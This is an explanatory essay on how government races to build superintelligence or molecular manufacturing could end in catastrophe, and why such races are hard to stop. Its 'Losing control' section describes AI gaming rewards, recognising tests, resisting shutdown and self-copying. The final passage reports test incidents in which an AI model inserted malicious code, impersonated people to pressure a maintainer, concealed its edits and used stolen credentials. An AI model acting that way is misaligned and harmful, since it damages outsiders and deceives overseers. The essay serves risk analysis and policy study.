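# Government races to build advanced AI or molecular manufacturing: how they could end in catastrophe and why they are hard to stop

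## The argument and where it came from

A technology race is a contest to be first to build something new. An arms race, strictly speaking, is a contest to hold more of the weapons that already exist, though writers often use "arms race" for both. Since the 1980s, a small group of engineers, philosophers and security scholars has asked what would happen if governments raced to build superintelligence or molecular manufacturing. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products by placing molecules under programmed control, with machines that can also build copies of themselves. They fear that governments would hurry, spend too little on safety, and cause a disaster none of them wanted.

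AI systems already exist and improve from month to month, but nobody has built a molecular factory. When Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, looked into the field in the mid-2010s, it found no scientific consensus that one could be built, even in principle. A US National Academy of Sciences report had left the question open, and Britain's Royal Society had been dismissive. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed the idea, also calls it "atomically precise manufacturing", and told Open Philanthropy (2015) that this means roughly the same as "molecular manufacturing". "Nanotechnology" now mostly refers to other things, such as new materials, which are not part of the argument.

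Older writings on AI also use the term "unfriendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for an AI with benevolent goals. An unfriendly AI is a very capable one whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, whether or not it hates anyone. Later writers call this "misaligned AI".

### The steps

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

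1. The first state to build the technology would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or disarm all the others. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which ended without the United States disarming the Soviet Union.
2. Governments come to believe this. The evidence here is what leaders say, fund and keep secret.
3. Haste and safety compete for time, money and staff. The accident records of the nuclear and space programmes bear on this, as do formal models, experiments and the conduct of AI companies today.
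4. A failure would harm everyone, including states that took no part. For AI the evidence comes from research on whether builders can keep control of very capable systems. For molecular manufacturing there is no machine to test, so writers reason from what a war would look like.
5. No state can safely stop alone, because its rivals would carry on. The history of arms control bears on this, and so does the practical problem of checking that a rival has really stopped.
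6. So a disaster that nobody wants becomes likely.

The five premises show that a race makes disaster more likely, but not that disaster is likely. That conclusion also requires an estimate of how dangerous the technology is when its builders are in a hurry, and people who accept all five premises can still disagree about that.

The claim about haste is open to question. In an abstract of April 2011, the AI-risk researchers Shulman and Armstrong gave an example of the trade-off between speed and safety. More computing power lets AI systems run faster or in more copies, which speeds up progress but leaves people unable to supervise the work in detail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later added in *Superintelligence* that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) argues that rivals would not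 share what they learned about making AI more capable either, so secrecy would slow the race as well as make it less safe, and the net effect is unclear.

The argument is about races between states, but companies build most of today's AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk predicts that the armed forces of powerful countries would not leave such research in private hands indefinitely. It allows for three exceptions: a jump in ability too sudden for any government to foresee, developers who stay hidden, and developers who move to a country that will shelter them.

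### Two states and two choices

The argument is usually put in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states each decide whether to develop the technology carefully or fast, without knowing what the other will do. The table ranks the results for each state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with State A's result first.

| | State B is careful | State B is fast |
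|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State B is careful, State A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from moving fast, because speed wins it the prize. If B moves fast, A gets 2 from moving fast too but only 1 from being careful, since it loses the race and still has to live with the consequences of B's haste. A therefore does better by moving fast whatever B does, and B can reason the same way about A. So both move fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

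This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both betrayed. When both states race, the result is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. Governments might therefore keep racing even if they all understand the danger.

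But the result depends on the numbers in the table. A government that feared an accident enough might rank joint care above winning by haste. If the 3s and 4s are swapped to reflect this, a state that faces a careful rival does best by being careful too, so joint care is also an equilibrium. Joint haste remains one, but each state now races only because it suspects that the other will, and good evidence of the rival's restraint could end the race. In the prisoner's dilemma such evidence would not end the race, because each state would most like to race against a careful rival. A government that feared a shared disaster more than a rival's victory would stay careful even if the rival did not. Much of the disagreement about real races is about which of these tables matches how governments rank the outcomes.

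Cooperation is also often possible when players meet repeatedly, because they can punish cheating in the next round. Shulman and Armstrong doubted that this would help much with AI. Other states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact, but a state that secretly broke an AI treaty and got far enough ahead might be able to ignore the sanctions.

A race is not always bad for the world. Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the police in the story gain when the suspects betray each other, and that customers gain when companies cannot agree to keep prices up. Races also generally speed up invention. This case differs because of the premise that a failure would harm everyone, including bystanders.

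### From nanotechnology to AI

The idea began with molecular manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation*, published in the spring of 1986, Drexler imagined tiny "assemblers" that bond atoms into chosen patterns. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might outcompete living things and spread too fast to stop. That spring, he co-founded the Foresight Institute to help secure the benefits of such technologies and avoid harm from careless or malicious use.

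The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, presents a scenario of rivalry between states. A Japanese government laboratory builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret. A French laboratory follows, and then the United States, with money from its Department of Defense. No great power is particularly hostile, and all have been at peace for years. But their military planners focus on what rivals could do rather than what they intend, and they find more and more ways in which the leader could safely strike first. Defences seem possible "in principle, but not in time". The scenario ends unresolved, with neither the negotiators nor the weapons designers ahead. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence that any of this would happen, but it shows how the premises could hold without an aggressor.

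Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, combined molecular manufacturing and general AI in one argument and gave a different account of what would start the race. He said no race had begun yet because nobody was close, and he expected one to start once assemblers seemed achievable with about five years of effort. He thought it unlikely that any nation would ever gain a decisive lead, but he expected rivals to fear that one might. He called this "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race", and he thought such a race would be unstable enough to end in war. This repairs an important weakness in the argument, because governments might still chase or fear a decisive advantage even if critics show that none is possible.

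The idea reached a much wider public when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took it up in *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products could all copy themselves. Joy thought an arms race over these technologies was possibly the gravest danger of all, because states would find it so hard to stop once it had started. He described a different kind of race, though, driven by companies seeking profit, with no wartime enemy to justify the hurry. He worried at least as much about what individuals and small groups might do. He proposed giving up some lines of research, and was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally.

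Bostrom (2002) included the argument in *Existential Risks*, a general study of dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He listed possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, and this entry included a runaway arms race between states. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, but he described it as a designer's mistake and did not mention rivals. Bostrom also argued that the danger would not be easy to prevent just because it was easy to foresee, since people had predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

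*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) added to the case that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and proposed Friendly AI as the precaution. A year later, Carl Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* extended the question of treaties to AI. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that might follow once AI improves AI.

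By 2011 Shulman and Armstrong had brought together nearly all the steps of the argument. They reasoned that the risk of an accident would fall on all humanity while the gains went to the winner, so each state would take more risk than was good for the world. They added that the states most optimistic or careless about the danger would tend to take the lead, so the average government's judgment might matter less than the rashest one's. States would have stronger reasons to agree on limits than they had with nuclear weapons, but compliance would be harder to verify. They also cautioned against drawing much from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its scientists did ask whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they concluded that this was extremely improbable. Their decision to go ahead is therefore weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive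 weapon to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe.

### Why the two technologies went together

An AI that can do AI research can help design its successor, and a molecular factory can make another factory, so both technologies can speed up their own growth. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*, which Open Philanthropy summarises, proposes production systems that could double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). With growth that fast, a head start of months could matter a great deal.

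Both technologies are also dual-use: the same work serves civilian and military ends. Joy found it hard to imagine governments confining such commercially valuable research to national laboratories. Bostrom pointed out that making dangerous nanomachines would not require the rare isotopes or large, conspicuous plants that reveal nuclear programmes.

Each technology might also help to build the other. Center on Long-Term Risk expected nanotechnology to keep making computers cheaper, which would make AI easier to develop, and expected AI to speed up nanotechnology enormously. It concluded that progress in either leaves less time to prepare for both. Bostrom drew nearly the opposite lesson and wanted superintelligence early, because it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences against them, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make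 superintelligence safer.

The parallel between AI and molecular manufacturing is weakest on what a failure would be. With AI, the builder might lose control during development, before any attack. The equivalent for molecular manufacturing is "grey goo", in which runaway replicators consume the living world, but Open Philanthropy reports Drexler's view that this could happen only by deliberate design. For molecular manufacturing, then, the disaster that harms everyone is chiefly war, a more familiar danger that governments could still avert after the technology had arrived.

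### Other dangers that look similar

A careful builder with no rivals could still make a fatal mistake. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that, when told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating machine and kills the person who asked. Competition takes away the time needed to deal with that hazard. Shulman and Armstrong thought it very probable that people could avoid such accidents, given plenty of time and a central effort devoted to safety. Someone who thinks the technical problem can't be solved at any speed has a reason to oppose building the technology at all, and the race adds little to that case.

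Terrorism could also cause a catastrophe without a race. Joy and Bostrom both feared that one malicious person with the right replicator might be enough. To keep molecular manufacturing out of the wrong hands, Bostrom was prepared to see a coalition of states use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused regulation. But such measures against terrorism might well worsen a rivalry between great powers.

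Shulman and Armstrong observed that ordinary military uses of AI, such as drones, do not much disturb the balance between leading powers, because a state that lags slightly can still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They saw the danger in a sudden acceleration of all research. But ordinary military AI may not stay separate from that danger. Center on Long-Term Risk considered robots a likely place for general AI to emerge first, since a robot has to pursue goals in the physical world, and thought military demand was one of the most likely causes of a race to build robots.

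## How molecular manufacturing could set off an unstable arms race

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In molecular manufacturing, tiny machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen places, in a chosen order, a method called positional assembly. Reactions would happen only where the machine put the ingredients, so the same machine could make many products by following different design files.

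Drexler's finished system is a "nanofactory", the size of a desktop machine or larger. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), it would take in simple molecules containing common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Drexler described how the factory would work in letters exchanged with the chemist Richard Smalley, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). The smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and conveyors would carry these to larger devices that would fit them into larger parts, and so on up to a product that a person could pick up. Drexler estimated that moving parts a million times smaller could run a million times as often, so each kilogram of factory would produce a million times as much.

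Nobody could design such a product atom by atom. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of a small think tank called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed a way around this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Engineers would first design and test a small set of "nanoblocks", each big enough to hold a computer or a motor. Product designers would then combine the blocks, much as programmers write software without thinking about transistors. They could also build another nanofactory from the blocks.

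### What a ten-day lead is worth

Suppose State A finishes a one-kilogram nanofactory that can copy itself in a day. The factory and all its copies keep copying themselves, so A has two factories after one day, four after two days, and 2ⁿ after n days. State B finishes an identical factory ten days after A and uses it the same way.

| Day | State A's factories | State B's factories |
|---|---|---|
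| 0 | 1 kg | none |
| 10 | 1 tonne | 1 kg |
| 20 | 1,049 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 30 | 1.07 million tonnes | 1,049 tonnes |

From day 10 onwards, A has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much capacity as B. In a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell, Phoenix used the same doubling time and got a billion factories in a month (*A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, 2014).

The table assumes that no factory breaks down and that neither state runs short of feedstock, power or space. Real growth would hit those limits, perhaps quite soon. Nobody knows how much energy a nanofactory would need. If building a kilogram of factory took as much electricity as making a kilogram of aluminium, about 15 kilowatt-hours, State A's thirtieth doubling would use about 8 billion kilowatt-hours. That is roughly two-thirds of what US power stations generate in a day, and the thirty-first doubling would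 use more than a full day's output.

These limits also make the lead temporary. If each state can support at most a million tonnes of factories, A stops growing at about day 30 and B catches up ten days later. A's government would know this, and would have a reason to use its thousandfold advantage before it disappeared.

Suppose that on day 20 A's factories stop copying themselves and start making weapons, each producing its own weight in weapons every day. A then makes 1,049 tonnes of weapons a day, but its capacity stops growing. If B's factories keep copying themselves, B matches A's capacity on day 30. By then A has about 10,500 tonnes of weapons and B has none.

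The lead matters less if both countries start with plenty of factories. Suppose civilians already used nanofactories to make everything except weapons, and each country had as many as its power supply allowed. A ten-day head start would then give the leader ten extra days of weapons production. That could still be decisive at the beginning, when B had no weapons, but it would matter less every week.

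Faster copying would shorten all these periods. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud suggested that mature systems might copy themselves in about fifteen minutes. A lead of two and a half hours would then give the same advantage as a ten-day lead in the example. He expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid.

### Why deterrence might fail

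Strategists speak of "arms race stability" when neither side gains much by building weapons faster than the other, and of "crisis stability" when neither gains by striking first. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable in both senses, because each superpower could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. Gubrud argued that two countries with molecular manufacturing would have neither kind of stability.

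Building nuclear missiles took years, so a government that noticed a rival's build-up late could still respond. With factories that copy themselves, a country that lost one generation would be outnumbered roughly two to one, and in the example above, a delay of two days leaves it outnumbered four to one. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful surprise attack. A government that only suspected its rival of starting would therefore be under pressure to start too, before it had time to find out.

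Gubrud's argument about striking first mainly concerns places where rival forces mix, such as the oceans and the space near Earth. During the Cold War, submarines helped to keep the peace because an attacker could not find them all. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make anything that large impossible to hide. Each side would fill the sea with small weapons, and the more there were, the closer each would be to its nearest enemy. An attacker could send its weapons a coded order in advance to strike at the same instant. The defender's weapons would have to wait for a warning signal, which takes time to arrive even at the speed of light. As the weapons crowded closer, the time needed to destroy a neighbour would shrink, and fewer of the defender's weapons would survive long enough to react.

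Gubrud also thought it unrealistic to expect two evenly matched sides. A country with poorer technology might start arming in secret to get ahead, then feel it had to attack before losing its lead. An established power might see a rival growing faster and attack while it still could.

Gubrud accepted that nuclear weapons would still deter attack until nanotechnology was very refined. Even then, he doubted that politicians would have the nerve to strike a large nuclear arsenal. But he described several ways the technology could weaken nuclear deterrence. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days. Factories could make interceptors in almost any number. Devices as small as insects could slip into a country and disable its missiles before a war began. A country that feared this could respond by building more warheads, and with molecular manufacturing it might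 build millions.

Gubrud's argument about delay is the stronger of the two, because it follows arithmetically from a short doubling time. His argument about mixed forces needs more assumptions. He did not estimate how much the first striker would gain, and a country that kept most of its weapons deep inside its own territory could lose everything it had at sea and still retaliate. He thought it unclear whether commanders would stay calm in such a confrontation, which is a weaker claim than saying they would have good reason to attack.

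### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's case

In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Phoenix's co-founder, Mike Treder (2005), credited mutually assured destruction and trade with keeping the great powers from fighting since 1945. He expected molecular manufacturing to weaken both.

Countries that could make what they needed from local materials would depend less on one another and so have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud had made a similar point and added that trade would decline just as countries gained the means to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space, which would give them more to quarrel over. But trade may never have been much of a safeguard, in which case losing it would matter less. The European powers traded heavily with each other before 1914 and went to war anyway.

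Treder's point about deterrence is more persuasive. Like Bostrom, he expected such weapons programmes to be harder to detect than nuclear ones, and he added that nanofactories would let engineers build and test new designs cheaply and quickly. Once a government had approved a design, its factories might produce huge numbers of weapons overnight. Counting a rival's weapons would then reveal little about its strength, which would depend on how many more it could make in the next week. Treder admitted that this uncertainty might make governments more cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to strike first. He expected more countries to have nanofactories than now have nuclear weapons, which would give regional conflicts more chances to escalate.

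Weapons made by molecular manufacturing would not have to be sophisticated. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies article *Systems of Mass Disruption* compares them to millions of petrol bombs, each arriving at a precise target. Without effective regulation of nanofactories, outsiders could detect almost no sign that a country was making them. New designs would also be destabilizing, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, because they would make existing weapons obsolete almost at once, so no country could build up a stockpile and feel safe.

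Phoenix thought that attackers would have a large advantage over defenders, because nanofactories could make many kinds of weapons in large numbers. According to GiveWell, he feared that a country might therefore force a rival to accept extremely intrusive surveillance, or launch a preventive attack to destroy the rival's technical base before it could build a nanofactory. Such a war could start before either side had any of the new weapons.

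KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) summarises a report in which the Center identified eleven dangers, including war, economic upheaval, environmental damage from the overuse of cheap products, and tiny surveillance devices. The Center also worried that governments might respond with abusive restrictions, and that these would create a black market in nanofactories, which would be easy to smuggle.

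In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Phoenix and Treder (2008) wrote that most nanotechnology posed no significant global danger, but thought that molecular manufacturing might create several risks "of global scope and high probability". They saw the main danger in how people would use the products, and put accidental releases second. The chapter has separate headings for economic and social disruption, destructive global government, radically enhanced intelligence, environmental damage and runaway replicators. In the summary of a related talk, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix listed a fast arms race leading to global war first.

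The phrase "high probability" only makes sense if the technology arrives and performs as the Center expected. The Center's arguments are also mostly the reasoning of two people, who had no working machine or comparable past case to check it against. However, at least one military writer, a US Navy officer, took the subject seriously. In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, Vandermolen (2006) told readers of the US Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal* that the technology could create whole new classes of weapons.

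### War and grey goo

In 1986 Drexler wrote that humanity could not risk "certain kinds of accidents" with machines that copy themselves. Most specialists now worry much less about these "grey goo" accidents than about deliberate use.

They changed their minds partly because the design changed. Drexler's early assemblers were small, separate machines that might conceivably survive outdoors. A nanofactory would sit in one place and depend on people for its feedstock and power. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the Center's list of five abilities that a grey goo machine would need in one tiny package:

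- movement through the environment
- a shell to keep out sunlight and stray chemicals
- a complete set of blueprints, and computers to read them
- a way of breaking down whatever it found into usable feedstock
- the means to turn that feedstock into copies of itself

A nanofactory has some of these abilities, but its parts would stop working if removed. Like Drexler, the Center concluded that ordinary use of the technology carried "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident. Someone could still build it on purpose. It would have almost no military or commercial value, but a blackmailer might want it, and the Center worried about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. Phoenix told GiveWell that someone would probably try eventually, though he expected other dangers to come well before that.

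An army would have little use for grey goo because it would threaten its owner too. Conventional weapons from a nanofactory would be easier to build and would attract more money, which is why Phoenix and Drexler wrote in 2004 that the danger belonged under "military competition and arms control". Grey goo and an arms race also call for different remedies. Freitas proposed banning only the most dangerous kinds of system, such as replicators that can live off the environment, and allowing the rest under regulation. His ban might prevent grey goo but would not prevent an arms race, because a nanofactory that cannot live off the environment can still make missiles.

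The claim of "absolutely no risk" calls for some caution, because Freitas worked at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and most of those who made the claim wanted to see the technology built. But Open Philanthropy heard much the same from people with less at stake. The physicist Richard Jones, a long-standing critic of Drexler's ideas, and the scientist Adam Marblestone both considered a grey goo catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely.

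### Whether anyone could build it

This scenario depends on an assembler, a machine that may be impossible to build. Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known argument against it. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction. He said these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they are made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

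In the letters that Baum introduced, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours without help. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build precise structures without fingers.

Smalley then objected that enzymes work only in water, and so cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. He argued that if Drexler's machines worked in water, they could make little beyond the materials of living things, and if they worked without it, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, as water does in a cell. Smalley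 agreed that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but said it is usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short".

So Drexler and Smalley ended up disagreeing about how long that list is. It is not quite empty. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2003 that researchers had already used the very fine tip of a scanning probe microscope to guide a chemical bond into place. But a factory would need many reliable reactions, each repeated an enormous number of times. Smalley did not prove that this was impossible, and Drexler had done calculations but had not built a machine.

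Drexler's last letter also contains an argument for racing. The technology would be so powerful, he wrote, that failing to develop it in a competitive world "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament". He had long argued that because it could be abused, it was essential for the United States and its allies to research it vigorously. A government could accept that reasoning before anyone had settled whether the chemistry would work.

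*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review that drew on a 2005 workshop of experts, gave the US Congress the independent opinion it wanted on molecular manufacturing. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a guide to what future factories could do. They thought nobody could yet predict the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed or the energy efficiency, and they recommended funding experiments. These unknowns matter most for an arms race. If factories took a year to copy themselves, a ten-day lead would give one side only about 2 per cent more of them. Molecular manufacturing could therefore be possible without producing the instability that Gubrud described.

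The feasibility of molecular manufacturing was still unsettled in 2015. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible, but two physicists doubted important parts of it. Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Jones could not see how engineers would get from soft machines, which use biological molecules in water, to the hard, dry machinery of a nanofactory, though he could not rule it out.

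Enthusiasts' forecasts have not done well so far. In 2003, the Federation of American Scientists published Phoenix's view that there was "very little doubt" molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. Ten years later, there was no nanofactory. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix still thought a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on the route. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports a more cautious estimate by the researcher Ben Snodin, who guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being possible at all. He stressed that his guess for 2040 was unstable, so it is best read as meaning that arrival by then is unlikely but worth some attention.

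### Whether a race has begun

Drexler favours a route that begins with proteins and DNA, because they can fold or assemble themselves into useful shapes. Engineers would use them to make simple positioning machines, then use those machines to make stiffer and more precise ones. AI has made the starting point much easier to reach, because programs can now predict how a protein will fold and design proteins that do not exist in nature. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to pioneers of both. But a protein that folds as planned is still far from a machine that places reactive molecules on command. Better proteins also do little to resolve Jones's doubts, which were about the later move from soft machines to hard ones.

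There is little evidence that governments are racing to build a nanofactory. The United States budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on molecular manufacturing. Phoenix had estimated worldwide spending on it at about $1 million a year, barring any secret project. These figures are more than a decade old, and a programme may have started since. Still, Gubrud expected a race to begin only when success seemed about five years away, and Snodin's estimate suggests that success is much further off.

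Phoenix told GiveWell that a secret programme to develop molecular manufacturing could succeed in as little as ten years, perhaps without any warning. Outsiders might notice if top physicists and chemists stopped publishing, but he thought a government could manage with less famous ones. He had come to prefer slow, open development by hobbyists and academics, which would give society time to adjust and make it less likely that one country would get far ahead. Others whom Open Philanthropy consulted disagreed about how plausible a secret project was, but they thought that without one, a close observer of the field would almost certainly see dangerous abilities coming.

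AI could also make molecular manufacturing arrive sooner, as the Center on Long-Term Risk expected. But 80,000 Hours points out that AI able to automate research would transform the world by itself. Governments would then probably be competing over the AI first.

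## How a race to superintelligence could end in catastrophe

The country that won a race to superintelligence would, for a time, be the only one with machines that do research. Shulman and Armstrong imagined this lasting months or a few years. If the leader used that time to start an intelligence explosion, its rivals might fall many generations of technology behind. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead that large was far more likely to let a country safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals than any single new generation of weapons.

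### What a year's lead is worth

Suppose State A builds an AI that can take over its research, and State B builds an equally good one a year later. The table shows A's lead when B's AI starts work, measured in years of progress at normal speed.

| Speed of A's research | A's lead if B is a year behind | A's lead if B is a month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 year | 1 month |
| 10 times normal | 10 years | 10 months |
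| 50 times normal | 50 years | about 4 years |

If B's research then runs as fast as A's, B stays one calendar year behind and never closes the gap in technology. Armed forces had no aeroplanes in 1895 but had atomic bombs fifty years later, in 1945.

Many researchers take the tenfold case seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But these are opinions about something that has never happened, and the fiftyfold case is only an illustration.

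A one-year lead would be short compared with the gaps between countries' first nuclear tests. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the two quickest followers had help, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. Without that help, the gaps might have been longer. But AI may spread faster than the bomb did, because a follower needs skilled people and computers rather than rare nuclear material.

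The table is also based on the assumption that faster research means faster weapons. The political scientist James Fearon questions this in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He points out that even a brilliant design for a swarm of drones still needs factories, production methods and armed forces that know how to use it. Suppose a new weapon normally takes four years of research and six of building, testing and training. Research at fifty times normal speed would cut the four years to about a month, but the weapon would still take just over six years. A one-year lead would run out long before it was ready. The lead would matter much more if AI sped up the factories too, or if the decisive weapon were software.

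Theft could also shorten the lead. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any project could keep its weights from a capable foreign intelligence service. Extreme security would cost a lot and might deter the best researchers, and gathering all the work in one place would make the project easier to destroy. If B stole A's system a month after A began using it, B would be one month behind instead of twelve. At fifty times normal speed, A's lead would then amount to about four years of progress rather than fifty, which might still matter a great deal but is much less likely to be decisive.

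### Whether AI could overcome nuclear weapons

Even a fifty-year lead might not be enough, because nuclear weapons are more than eighty years old and still deter far stronger countries. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

To escape this, he argues, a country with superhuman AI would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at the same moment. Thousands of steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so even a very intelligent machine could not determine the odds of success. The defender could add decoys, or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which no machine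 could predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the other side could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or release them from underwater drones. Fearon thinks only something like mind control would defeat all these precautions.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it gives no reason to think that disarming a nuclear power is possible. It also applies to anyone confident that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A better reply to Fearon is that decoys and new submarines take years to build, and a leader whose research ran fifty times faster might not give its rivals that long. But existing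 submarines and mobile launchers would still be hard to find, so on present evidence Fearon has the stronger case.

His argument concerns what one state could do to another, and he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves, so the argument does not settle whether a race would be dangerous. Governments may also act on a mistaken belief, as Gubrud warned about nanotechnology. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues in the same collection that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for peace than what the technology can do.

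### The Manhattan trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general ability. Katzke and Futerman examined the case for such a race on its own terms. They say it rests on two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, which is why a state would need to win. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first, which is why a state would face determined rivals.

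They then argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence can overpower any armed force, a builder that loses control of it is in mortal danger. If rivals know it is coming, they have a reason to attack before it is built. And if the winner can dominate every other state, the few people who control the system can also dominate their own country.

This argument works only against people who accept the assumptions. Someone who wants to lead in AI for economic growth, or who agrees with Fearon, can ignore it. It is strongest against those who call for a race because they think the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

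### Losing control

Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of superintelligence is a greater risk if it brings a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely a builder is to lose control. The damage would be greater, because the system would by definition be stronger than the armed forces that might try to stop it. Loss of control would also be more likely. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave the builder very little time to find out whether methods that controlled a weaker system still worked on a stronger one.

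Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. As Rendall and colleagues explain, a system may behave well in training for many different reasons, so its behaviour there does not show what it will do elsewhere. Tests may not show this either, since the most advanced models can often recognise a test. Gaining power and resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI achieve almost any goal. An AI with the wrong goals might therefore behave well while it was weak and cause great harm once it was strong. By then it might have copied itself to other computers, or be able to persuade people to leave it running.

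Much of this is still conjecture. Rose Hadshar, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential threat or that they pose none.

Some newer evidence comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing whether AI agents could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that tested Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, which confirmed the figures in *An alignment assessment of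 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to accept the code.

Anthropic separately reported four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

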